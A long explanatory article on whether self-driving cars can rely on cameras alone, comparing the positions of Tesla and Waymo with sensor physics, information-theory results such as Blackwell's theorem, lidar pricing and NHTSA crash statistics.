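# Can a self-driving car rely on cameras alone? What camera video contains, what it lacks, and what the evidence shows

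## The argument for cameras alone and where it came from

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and accelerates, using sensors that detect the road and traffic. Companies disagree about which sensors these cars need. The electric-car maker Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project and runs driverless taxis in several American cities, combines cameras with lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves.

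Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave a short case for cameras alone in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk at the ScaledML conference on 29 January. Asked by an audience member why he was so convinced, he replied that many people in the room had driven there with their own eyes, and that every other human and animal gets around the same way. He concluded that self-driving is an AI problem, not a sensor problem, because "the cameras have enough information already" and what remains is to extract it. He said other companies use more sensors because engineers settled on them around 2008, when software could not get enough out of video, and that AI has now made those sensors unnecessary. New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's 'need AI, not sensors' claim* reported that the remark drew anger online and that many people replied by pointing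 to Waymo.

Tesla's driving software takes in video from eight five-megapixel cameras, along with route instructions, the car's own speed and steering, and sound, which helps with sirens. Strictly speaking, the microphones are a second kind of outside sensor, so "cameras alone" is not quite exact, though neither side of the debate makes an issue of it. A single neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, processes all these inputs and issues steering and acceleration commands 36 times a second. Engineers call this an end-to-end design. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input come to about two billion tokens, the small units in which a network processes data, and the network has to reduce them to two numbers. The hard part is learning which tokens are the reason for braking and which merely happened to be there when a human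 braked. To address this, Tesla picks out rare and instructive moments from its customers' driving, which adds up to very roughly 500 years a day.

In a talk to start-up founders, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, answered the argument without naming Tesla. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) covered the talk at the start of August. Dolgov agreed that people drive with their eyes, and he called cameras a very reasonable choice for a product that assists a driver or only has to come close to human performance. But he argued that for a company that wants a driverless car with a far better safety record than a person's, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", as transcribed in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO*.

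The curve plots safety against effort. Dolgov described reliability as a ladder of nines (90 per cent, 99 per cent, 99.9 per cent and so on) on which each further nine takes about ten times the work of the one before. A system can gain the first few nines quickly and perform well in a demonstration, then stop improving well short of what a driverless car needs. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Andrew Miller quotes a Tesla figure of about 505,000 miles between major collisions for the average American driver. That is roughly two collisions per million miles, so a system would need between five and six nines of reliability per mile just to match human drivers.

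Both men were defending what their companies had already built, and neither statement is a measurement. Dolgov's examples include a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera image was almost empty while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Such scenes show that cameras sometimes miss what other sensors catch, but they don't establish the level at which camera performance stops improving, which is the point in dispute. Waymo has more systematic evidence from training its models with one or more sensors removed. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that visibility was far better with all three types of sensor, but Axios reported no figure.

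The two companies agree that a person can drive by sight, but they differ on how good the driving has to be and whether someone is there to catch a mistake.

### What a camera, a lidar and a radar measure

A camera measures how much light arrives from each direction. The lens sends light from one direction to one small patch of the sensor, a pixel, and filters separate the colours. Tesla's eight cameras would deliver about 1.4 billion pixel readings a second at 36 frames a second, the rate at which Tesla's simulator generates video. Of the three sensors, only the camera can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. A pixel does not record how far the light travelled, so a small car nearby and a large lorry further off can fill the same part of the image. Software has to estimate distance from apparent size, movement or a second viewpoint, and it has to compare frames to estimate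 speed. A camera emits no light of its own, so it depends on the sun, street lamps and headlights, and it does poorly in darkness and glare.

A lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and times their echoes. The distance to an object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo, halved because the light travels out and back. An echo from 100 metres away returns after about 670 billionths of a second. Repeating the measurement in many thousands of directions produces a point cloud, a set of points with measured positions in space. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* reports millimetre precision for its lidar. A few centimetres is the more usual specification for a car lidar, and the difference hardly matters for driving. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at night as by day. It cannot read text or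 the colour of a traffic light, most models have to compare successive scans to find speed, and rain, snow and fog scatter the pulses. Its images have also been much coarser than a camera's, though the gap is closing. Earlier car lidars scanned 64 or 128 lines. Huawei now has one with 896, and the Chinese manufacturer RoboSense has a design that reaches 2,160, according to research by the market analyst Sigmaintell in 金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026).

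A radar sends out radio waves and measures both distance and speed from their echoes. Waves that bounce off an approaching car return at a slightly higher frequency because of the Doppler effect. At 77 gigahertz, where most car radars work, a closing speed of 30 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 15 kilohertz. The radar can measure this shift directly, whereas a camera system has to infer speed from how the image changes. Only movement towards or away from the radar counts, so a pedestrian who walks straight across the car's path produces very little shift. Radio waves also pass through fog, dust and heavy rain that would blind a camera. However, their wavelength is thousands of times longer than that of light, so an antenna small enough to hide behind a bumper cannot separate neighbouring directions finely. An ordinary car radar cannot detect colour or writing, gives only a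 vague idea of shape, and may have trouble telling a stopped car from a metal sign above the road.

### Who catches the mistake, and how far ahead

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human constantly watches the road and takes over when necessary. The "Full Self-Driving" software that Tesla sells to private owners is Level 2, and Tesla added "Supervised" to its name in 2024. At Level 3, the human may look away in certain conditions but must take over on request. According to the Chinese journalist 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*, Mercedes-Benz is working on a Level 3 project with the lidar maker Hesai, whose chief executive said in November that the project was on schedule.

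At Level 4, or driverless operation, the car drives itself within the places and conditions its operator has set, and no human needs to be ready to take over. If it meets something it cannot handle, it has to bring itself to a safe stop. Waymo's taxis work at this level, and so do Tesla's in Austin, Texas, on a much smaller scale. Tesla had just removed the human safety monitors from its Austin taxis when Elluswamy spoke.

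The case for cameras alone depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the driver is also watching the road, so a camera failure does little harm if the driver notices it in time. At Level 4, no driver is there to catch it. Good supervised driving is therefore evidence about the car and the human together, and Waymo calls the idea of reaching Level 4 by steadily improving a Level 2 product "a false summit". Waymo never sold a Level 2 product and has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning does not depend on who makes it.

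Without a human in reserve the car has to detect every obstacle early enough to stop for it. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The first term is the road covered during the delay, the second the road covered while braking. Take a car at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres, or 67 miles, per hour) with a delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared. The delay uses up 15 metres and the braking 900/12 = 75, which makes 90 metres. If a wet road halves the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the total rises to 165. Every further tenth of a second of hesitation adds 3 metres.

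The stated ranges of cameras and lidar are both long enough. Tesla estimates that its cameras can detect vehicles about 250 metres ahead on a highway, Miller reports, and Sigmaintell puts the useful range of passenger-car lidar at about 200 metres. But those ranges are for favourable conditions, and Tesla's is for a whole vehicle. A tyre lying in the lane or a person in dark clothes is much harder to detect at 90 metres. The car also keeps moving while the software processes the frames it needs before braking hard. Ten frames at 36 a second take more than a quarter of a second, in which the car travels about 8 metres.

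### From Dickmanns's Mercedes to Tesla Vision

Elluswamy's claim about 2008, that engineers used lidar and radar to make up for weak software, is fairly accurate, though not completely.

Cars drove themselves using cameras before they used lidar. In 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes saloons with a wide-angle and a telephoto pair of cameras, and they kept their lane and overtook other cars on European motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour. A 1,600-kilometre journey the next year was 95 per cent autonomous. In an essay on this history, Miller identifies computing power as the main bottleneck, because the computers could handle only small regions of each image at a time. Elluswamy makes the same point. Miller also notes that the system judged distance by comparing frames taken at different moments, so when a car cut in sharply, it needed several frames to measure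 how close the car was. Faster computers shorten that delay but cannot eliminate it, because the method depends on observing movement.

Developers turned to using many sensors during a series of races run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which wanted driverless supply trucks. In the first, in 2004, no vehicle finished the 142-mile desert course. The best, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, managed 7.4 miles before it got stuck on a rock. A year later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours with five laser scanners, a colour camera and two radars. Miller credits the difference to sensor fusion, the combining of data from several sensors into one estimate. But Sandstorm had also carried cameras, lidar and radar, so by this account the improvement came largely from the software that merged the data,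 not from new kinds of sensor. Supporters of Tesla could therefore cite the races as fairly as supporters of Waymo.

Carnegie Mellon's Boss, which won a race through a mock city in 2007, carried 11 lidars, four radars and several cameras, which together cost more than $250,000, not counting the computers. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had overseen Stanley's victory. It took the same approach, as did nearly everyone who followed.

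Computer vision then improved abruptly. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in image recognition, and within a few years networks could find cars and pedestrians in camera images with high accuracy. In 2016 Tesla began fitting all its cars with cameras and a computer for eventual self-driving. On 22 April 2019, at Tesla's Autonomy Day, chief executive Elon Musk dismissed lidar as "a fool's errand" and said anyone relying on it was doomed.

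Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, made the fuller argument that day. He opened by saying that the audience had driven there without shooting lasers out of their eyes, a point Elluswamy would repeat seven years later. He then argued that people built the roads for human sight, so only vision can pick up the information in signs, lights and markings. He also said that lidar makes the early stages easy, which gives a team a false sense of progress while the vision problem remains unsolved. The point about signs shows that a car needs cameras, which Waymo has never disputed, but not whether it needs anything else. The "crutch" argument about lidar concerns how engineering teams behave, and it is less convincing now that Waymo runs driverless taxis with lidar.

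The argument was also about cost. Miller writes that in 2019 a Waymo car might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment cost perhaps $2,000. Cheaper hardware put more cars on the road, and the extra driving they recorded made the networks better. Tesla had over a billion miles of data, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Musk forecast that more than a million Teslas would have complete self-driving features by the middle of 2020, but that did not happen.

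Critics doubted that there would ever be enough data. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, the computer scientist Kilian Weinberger argued that returns from more data diminish and that rare situations eventually become unique ones, for which nobody can train a network. This is a serious objection, but it applies to any system that learns from examples, whatever its sensors. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026) reports that both camera-only cars and cars that combine sensors still fail to recognise unusual scenes reliably.

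Tesla kept a forward radar in its cars after Autonomy Day but began removing it in 2021, for a reason that had little to do with cost. InsideEVs, reporting Karpathy's defence of the decision, quotes a post in which Musk asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered vision, because it is much more precise, and reasoned that if the software always follows the cameras when the two conflict, the radar only adds confusion. For a while after the switch, new cars came without working automatic emergency braking or forward-collision warning, and Tesla lost a safety award as a result, at least temporarily. In 2022 Tesla also dropped its ultrasonic sensors, small devices in the bumpers that use sound to measure distance when parking.

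Accounts differ on whether Tesla has since brought back radar. Miller reports that Tesla quietly added a high-resolution radar to its newer hardware in late 2023 and fed its data into the driving network, but Elluswamy's January 2026 list of the network's inputs does not include radar. Some cars may carry a radar that the driving software does not use, which would reconcile the two accounts, but Elluswamy's is the better authority on how Tesla's cars drive today.

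### Sensors and prices at the end of 2026

Few carmakers besides Tesla leave out both lidar and radar. Even XPeng, the best-known Chinese carmaker to turn against lidar, kept radar when it launched its P7+ saloon without lidar in late 2024. Lidar has become ordinary equipment elsewhere in China, where carmakers fitted more than 1.3 million units to passenger cars in the first four months of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026). The lidar maker RoboSense alone had contracts for 197 car models by the end of September, 91 of them already in mass production, according to Gasgoo's *Robotics Nears Half of Revenue as RoboSense Reduces Reliance on Automakers* (2026). Its customers include BYD, Geely and Volkswagen. Lidar is also available outside the luxury market. Li Auto now offers up to four lidars on its L6, a car in the 250,000-yuan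 class (about $37,000), according to Hesai's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

American carmakers have moved more slowly. General Motors' Cadillac brand has ordered Hesai's long-range lidar, according to Hesai's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), but no Cadillac with that lidar is on the road yet. Rivian, an electric-car maker, plans a lidar version of its R2, which will not reach customers before 2027. In *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*, an owner's editorial, Castillo (2026) argues that cameras have improved so much that the company could drop the lidar.

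| Company | Sensors for the outside scene | Where it uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Eight cameras | Level 2 in private cars; driverless taxis in Austin |
| Waymo | Cameras, lidar and radar | Level 4 taxis |
| Mobileye | Cameras and basic radar; lidar as well for robotaxis | Supplies many carmakers |
| XPeng | Cameras and radar, without lidar, on the P7+ | Private cars |
| Li Auto | Cameras, radar and up to four lidars | Private cars |
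| Rivian | Cameras and radar; lidar on a version of the R2 from 2027 | Private cars |
| General Motors | Cameras and radar; Cadillac has ordered lidar | Private cars |

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier known for camera-based driver assistance, does not rely on cameras alone for its robotaxi. Miller writes that it builds one subsystem that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on lidar and radar alone, and runs the two in parallel. Like Tesla, Mobileye wants its cameras to be sufficient for driving, but it adds the second subsystem in case they are not.

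Price used to be the most obvious reason to leave lidar out. The 64-beam unit on many early self-driving cars cost more than $75,000 in 2007. Sigmaintell estimates that a mainstream car lidar cost around $80,000 in 2016 and costs about $200 now. It expects carmakers worldwide to install about 7.2 million this year, up from 3.8 million in 2025. Hesai's accounts show a similar price. In the third quarter of 2026, its lidar product revenue was $145.2 million on 729,673 units, or about $199 each, including robot lidars. Its average revenue per unit in yuan fell by a quarter in a year, from about 1,790 to 1,334.

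A driverless taxi needs more than one lidar, and better ones. Sigmaintell expects more than six per robotaxi by 2030. Six at the average price would cost about $1,200, though long-range units surely cost more than the average. Electrek has heard, from a source it does not name, that Waymo is close to $60,000 for a complete vehicle, including sensors and computers, which would leave Tesla an advantage of roughly $20,000 a car. Each extra sensor also brings wiring, cleaning, calibration and computing, so leaving it out saves more than its purchase price. Dolgov warned that a bet against lidar based on today's prices rests on a number with "a fairly short shelf life". That warning looks sound after the last few years, and Elluswamy did not mention price in his answer in January.

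## What it means for cameras to hold enough information

When Elluswamy says that cameras already have enough information, he makes three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the video contains the information, meaning that when the car has to act, the recording would look different if a person were standing in the road than if the road were empty. The second is that a network can extract this information after learning from a finite number of examples, and can do so within a few hundredths of a second. The third is that the video contains it often enough to achieve the safety record the operator wants.

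The evidence companies show usually bears on only one of these. Dolgov's dust storm example concerns what the video contained, and a clip of a Tesla avoiding a crash concerns what the software extracted. Neither gives a frequency, which is what a driverless taxi service most needs.

### What software cannot put back

Information theory measures information by how far an observation reduces uncertainty. Let Y be what the car needs to know, such as whether an obstacle is in its lane, and let X be what the cameras record. The information that X carries about Y is

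I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y), the entropy, is the uncertainty about Y beforehand and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after the recording arrives. If the recording would look the same with or without the obstacle, the two terms are equal and the information is zero.

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what computation can do about this. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it for any function t applied to the data:

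I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Whether the function is a sharpening filter or a neural network with billions of parameters, its output cannot carry more information about the road than the camera image X, because it depends on the road only through X. A network may still fill in a patch of glare with a plausible lane, because it has learned what lanes usually look like. That knowledge comes from training, not from the image, so the filled-in lane will probably be empty even if the glare hides a pedestrian.

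The inequality is easy to overstate because X stands for everything the system has recorded, including earlier frames, the other cameras, the car's speed and the sound from its microphones. If the sun washes out one frame, a pedestrian recorded a second earlier is still in the data, and the software can infer that he is probably nearby. The inequality also guarantees only that a limit exists. It doesn't give the limit's value or show that a particular set of cameras is near it on an ordinary drive.

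### A blinded camera and a mediocre radar

A small calculation shows how much harm a limit of this kind causes. Suppose a camera looks straight into a low sun and its picture of the lane is uniformly white, so it gives no evidence of whether an obstacle is there. An obstacle is present 1 time in 10,000. A crash does 1,000 units of harm, and braking does 1, from the delay and the risk of being hit from behind. Braking always prevents the crash. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

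A car that never brakes has a loss of 1,000 one time in 10,000, or 0.1 on average, while a car that always brakes has a loss of 1. The blinded car does best to drive on, and no improvement in its software can bring its average loss below 0.1, because the white picture is the same whether or not it needs to brake.

Suppose the car also has a radar that detects 90 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of clear moments, and the car brakes at every alarm. Missed obstacles then contribute 0.01 to the average loss and braking contributes about 0.001. The total is about 0.011, roughly a ninth of the loss without radar.

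| Policy | Average cost of crashes | Average cost of braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always brake | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brake at each alarm, 0.1% false alarms | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Brake at each alarm, 20% false alarms | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

More than nine in ten of the good radar's alarms are false. Braking is still right, because an 8 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is far worse than a certain loss of 1. The radar's answer carries less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the obstacle, compared with one bit for a coin toss, while the millions of white pixels carry none. A count of pixels or tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has the information it needs.

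### Why another sensor cannot hurt an ideal driver

The statistician David Blackwell gave the general form of this reasoning. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if, for every set of possible actions and losses, a statistician can attain with the first any result attainable with the second. A sensor is an experiment in this sense. He proved that one experiment is more informative than another whenever its results can be turned into the other's by adding randomness, without knowing the true state of the world. He proved the converse only for a world with two possible states, such as obstacle or no obstacle, and the general theorem followed in 1953.

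*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the modern version of Blackwell's theorem as three equivalent conditions for comparing two sensors. The second sensor's output is a noisy version of the first's; every strategy available with the second is also available with the first; and every rational decision-maker, whatever the stakes and prior beliefs, likes the first at least as much. The output of cameras alone counts as a noisy version of the output of cameras and lidar together, since anyone can produce it by discarding the lidar data. The best policy using cameras and lidar can therefore never be worse than the best policy using cameras alone.

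The table's last row shows that adding a radar can do harm if the designer uses it carelessly. A radar with 20 per cent false alarms more than doubles the loss if the car brakes at every alarm. The ideal driver would ignore that radar and keep the loss at 0.1. In this example, ignoring the radar becomes the better choice when its false-alarm rate exceeds about 9 per cent.

Blackwell's ordering does not rank cameras alone against lidar alone, because neither output is a noisy version of the other. Lidar cannot reproduce the colour of a traffic light, and a camera does not time the light that reaches it, so there is no general answer to whether lidar is better than cameras. Blackwell also showed that if one experiment's output is a noisy version of another's, this remains true when each is combined with the same independent third experiment. A better camera is therefore still worth having on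 a car with lidar, as long as the errors of the two sensors are independent.

Blackwell's result doesn't refute Elluswamy, because an extra sensor that never makes the best policy worse may also make it no better. If the cameras already provide all the information that matters, lidar adds nothing to the best policy and still costs money. Musk's rule that the software should believe vision whenever radar disagrees assumes that they do. The rule is sound when the camera has a clear view, but for the blinded car it removes the whole benefit of the radar and returns the average loss to 0.1.

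### A ceiling on what a sensor allows

Blackwell's ordering does not show how much a sensor helps with a particular task. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) tried to quantify this in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*. They open with the dispute between Tesla and Waymo and ask whether there is a fundamental limit on how low a camera-only car's collision rate can go, meaning a limit that holds for any software, training method or amount of computing power.

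Their bound for a single decision needs two quantities. One is q, the best average reward that a robot can earn by ignoring its sensor and always taking the same action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is I, the information that the sensor's reading carries about the state of the world. In its basic form, the bound on the best achievable reward is the largest p that satisfies

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

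The left side measures how far apart two biased coins are, one that lands heads with probability p and one with probability q. The sensor's information limits how far the score p can rise above the blind score q. If a blind robot succeeds at a task half the time, a sensor that supplies 0.1 nats of information (one bit is about 0.69 nats) allows a success rate of at most 0.72. With 0.5 nats, the limit rises to 0.95. Majumdar and colleagues call this limit the task-relevant information potential, and they extend it to sequences of decisions by working backwards from the last one.

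Because q depends on the task, the same sensor can be ample for one task and useless for another. In one example, a robot starts in a row of five cells, one of which contains lava and another the goal. Moving left, right, right leads to the goal from any safe starting cell. That fixed sequence earns 3.425 points with no sensing, and the upper bound with a sensor that returns pure noise is 3.5. A car on an empty, fenced road is in a similar position, unlike a car on a street lined with parked vans.

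Their obstacle-avoidance example comes closer to driving. A simulated robot faces six randomly placed posts about a metre ahead and chooses one of ten preset paths. It scores 1 if it gets through and 0 if it hits something, so its average score is its chance of a safe passage. A depth sensor measures distance along a fan of rays, with random errors and an occasional missed post. With five rays, the ceiling for any software was 79 per cent, but a neural network with 50 rays got through about 86 per cent of the time. Likewise, a network with a sensor that reached 1.5 metres beat the ceiling for one that reached 0.9 metres.

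A proof of this form would settle the argument about cars if it set a ceiling for the best possible camera-only system and a measured multi-sensor system performed above it. Majumdar and colleagues do not attempt this, and it would be difficult for two reasons. First, they knew the exact error pattern of their simulated depth sensors, whereas the calculation for a car would require the probability of every possible picture given every possible scene. Second, the bound becomes loose when accidents are rare. In the blinded-camera example, rescaled so that a crash scores 0 and an uneventful moment scores 1, never braking already scores 0.9999 on average. Only 0.0001 units of information are then enough to raise the ceiling to 1. The mediocre radar supplies about six times that, so its ceiling would be a perfect score even though it misses one obstacle in ten.

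### Two billion tokens in, two numbers out

All these results describe a driver with unlimited computing power who knows every probability. Xu and colleagues built their theory for observers with limited computing power. Their example is an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's sense it contains the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it, but to anyone else it is noise. They therefore measure usable information relative to the set of models an observer can run, as the improvement in prediction that the best model in the set gains from seeing the data. On this measure, computation can create information, since decoding the message lets a reader learn plans they could not extract before.

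This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the total information in a video, not the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), discussing the same theory, says that processing adds no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. Better AI can raise the usable information in a video towards the total that the cameras recorded. Elluswamy's case assumes that this total is ample and that most of the gap is in the usable information.

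Tesla's network shows how wide that gap can be, because it has to reduce two billion tokens to two numbers. In 30 seconds the cameras record some 43 billion pixel readings. If each token covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, that makes 1.7 billion tokens, not counting those for the route, speed and sound. The car needs this long history to keep track of who arrived first at a stop sign, and Elluswamy thinks that even 30 seconds may be too short in theory. Every 28 milliseconds the network has to find the few tokens that matter for its next command.

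Training on finite data makes that harder. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a sample. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so making it ten times tighter takes about a hundred times the data. It also loosens as the set of models grows richer, and networks that can handle two billion tokens form a very rich set. Tesla's answer is its fleet, which accumulates five hundred years of driving a day, or about 4.4 million hours. At that rate, something that happens once in ten million hours happens to a Tesla every two or three days, or about 160 times a year. The company still has to notice those moments and keep the data.

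There is good evidence that extraction of this kind can work. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk at a computer-vision workshop, Elluswamy showed a clip in which a car ahead begins to spin on a highway, and the Tesla brakes at about 4 metres per second squared before that car hits the barrier and bounces back into the lane. The clue, he says, was that the other car was turning faster than a lane change requires. Lidar would have measured the car's position well, but the braking depended on predicting what would happen next. Much of driving depends on such predictions, and there the AI problem is the main one. However, Tesla chose the clip, and Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest part of the work, because a network that does well on recorded drives may still drive badly.

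The finite-data problem also affects extra sensors. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, an additional input never lowers usable information if the set of models includes ones that ignore it. Many networks meet this condition, called optional ignorance, often because training can set the weights on an input to zero. But training may not find those weights, so a trained system can get worse with more sensors even though an ideal one cannot.

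### What human drivers prove

People drive with two eyes, so the light that reaches a windscreen must carry enough information to drive as people do. This argument is valid, and Dolgov accepts it. It refutes the claim that driving is impossible without lidar. But Elluswamy's conclusion also requires that a car's cameras record what the eye would, that the car's computer can do what the brain does with that information, and that human-level safety is the goal.

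Sharpness is the easiest of the eye's abilities to compare with a camera's. A person with normal sight can resolve details one-sixtieth of a degree across, or about 60 pixels per degree. A five-megapixel picture is roughly 2,800 pixels wide, so a camera has about 56 pixels per degree with a lens that covers 50 degrees, which is close to the eye, and about 23 with a lens that covers 120 degrees. At 90 metres, the stopping distance from 108 kilometres per hour on a dry road, a person half a metre wide is about 18 pixels wide in the narrower view and 7 in the wider one.

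The eye has this sharpness only in a small central area, about two degrees across, so a driver has to keep moving it to cover the road. Fixed cameras cover every direction at once and don't get distracted. But a driver can lean forward to see past a parked van or a windscreen pillar, lower a sun visor or squint. The eye also copes with a wider range of brightness than a camera does in a single exposure.

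Miller objects that people do not drive by sight alone. They also hear sirens and shouts, and feel vibration, sideways forces and the loss of grip. This objection applies more to the slogan than to the cars, since Tesla's network also takes in sound, speed and steering data. Miller adds that people can read other drivers' intentions from their faces and gestures. A sharp enough camera captures these, so the doubt is whether the software can interpret them.

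The brain is harder to compare with a car's computer. People's brains can turn this light into competent driving, and nothing known rules out a computer that does the same. But the computer in a car sold today may not be able to do it in 28 milliseconds, and only the car's performance on the road can show whether it can.

Elluswamy's goal is not limited to matching human sight. When an audience member asked whether Tesla would add things like mirrors at intersections, he called them "cherry on the cake", infrastructure that could improve the result further once the core problem is solved. He thus concedes Blackwell's point that information from outside the car's cameras could improve its driving. He and Dolgov disagree about whether that improvement is a refinement or a condition for removing the driver.

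### How far attention alone could go

Crashes by human drivers give a rough idea of how much a car could gain just by paying attention. Investigators for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) classifies these crashes by the last failure before each one. The shares below are of all crashes.

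| Last failure before the crash | Estimated crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driver did not recognise the hazard (inattention, distraction, poor lookout) | 845,000 | 39% |
| Driver made a bad decision (too fast, misjudged a gap) | 684,000 | 31% |
| Driver handled the car badly | 210,000 | 10% |
| Driver asleep or similar | 145,000 | 7% |
| Other driver error | 162,000 | 7% |
| Fault in the vehicle | 44,000 | 2% |
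| Slick road | 26,000 | 1.2% |
| Glare | 9,000 | 0.4% |
| Blocked view | 6,000 | 0.3% |
| Fog, rain or snow | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| Other or unknown | 56,000 | 3% |

Failures to pay attention or stay awake account for about 45 per cent of crashes, while glare, blocked views and weather together account for less than 1 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a camera-only car that never lost concentration and never took a risk could become many times safer than human drivers before poor visibility limited further improvement. They support Tesla's position better than the remark that people drive with their eyes.

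Taken at face value, however, the table hides much of the role of visibility. NHTSA warns that the last failure before a crash is not its cause. A driver who goes too fast in fog counts under bad decisions, and one who fails to notice a man in dark clothes probably counts under recognition. The glare estimate also rests on few cases, and its margin of error is as large as the estimate. A newer study, *Headlight glare in police-reported crash data*, likewise found a low level of reported crashes from oncoming headlights, but it too depends on what drivers and police wrote down.

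The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reviewed more than 5,000 of the same crashes and classified the driver's role in each. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), 23 per cent came from sensing and perceiving errors alone, which include impeded visibility and distraction, and another 10 per cent from incapacity, such as drink, drugs, illness or sleep. A car with perfect perception that otherwise decided as people do would prevent about a third of crashes, making it 1.5 times as safe. To prevent the rest, it would have to decide differently, above all by driving more slowly and leaving more room. Speeding and other planning errors played a part in about 40 per cent of the crashes, and correcting them doesn't require a sensor.

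Attention matters more in the most dangerous situations. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a Waymo paper, reconstructed fatal collisions and replayed 16 conflicts with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger, which no real person can keep up. The model cut the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent and Waymo's system cut it by 93 per cent, so human attention removed most of the risk and Waymo's system left less than half of the rest. We can't attribute that difference to lidar, because the model also reacts at human speed and a camera-only computer could react faster. The sample is small, and Waymo was testing its own product.

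How much the remainder matters depends on the safety target. Waymo already reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, according to Quartz (2026), and a rival that has to match this cannot neglect rare failures. In the earlier example of the blinded camera, with its invented costs, suppose that glare blinds the camera in one moment out of 1,000 and that in the other 999 it misses only one obstacle in 10,000. Crashes in the clear moments then add an average cost of 0.00001 per moment, and crashes in the blinded moments add 0.0001, ten times as much. Halving the errors in clear conditions would cut the total by less than 5 per cent. The safety curve therefore flattens in the way Dolgov described, and the frequency of blindness determines the level at which it flattens, however good the network is.

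A camera car can lower that level by slowing down, an option the example left out. It needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second but only about 26 from 15, so a view too short for the first speed may be long enough for the second. Slower driving reduces the information the task requires, as the lava robot's fixed moves did. However, it makes the service slower and, on a motorway, creates the danger of being much slower than the traffic behind. It also works only if the car detects in time that its cameras can no longer see far enough.

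## Glare, darkness, fog and dirt: what light reaches the sensor

How often a camera fails to see the road depends on the light that reaches its sensor. At night too little arrives, and in glare more arrives than the sensor can measure. Fog, dust and a dirty windscreen block some of the light from the road and scatter in light from elsewhere.

### Photon noise at night

Light arrives as photons, which land on the sensor at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons measures brightness to within about 1 per cent, and one that collects 100 to within about 10 per cent. Better electronics cannot remove this noise, because the randomness is in the light itself.

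A lit street at night is still dark for a camera. American guidance recommends 20 lux on a pedestrian crossing, while an overcast day provides about 10,000. Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2025) announced a car sensor with pixels 2.1 thousandths of a millimetre wide. By a rough estimate, such a pixel behind a typical lens collects about 25 photons from a dark surface in a hundredth of a second under 20 lux, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. On the overcast day it would collect 500 times as many in the same time, for a ratio of about 110.

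A network can reduce the effect of photon noise by pooling neighbouring pixels. A person 90 metres away covers about 1,100 pixels in a camera with a 50-degree lens, and pooling them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √1,100, or 33. If the person's clothes are 20 per cent darker than the road, the difference in one pixel is 5 photons and the noise is also 5, which is too much to pick the person out. Over the whole figure, the difference is about 30 times the noise. Photon noise alone therefore does not stop a good camera from detecting a pedestrian on a lit street, which supports Tesla's case for relying on cameras.

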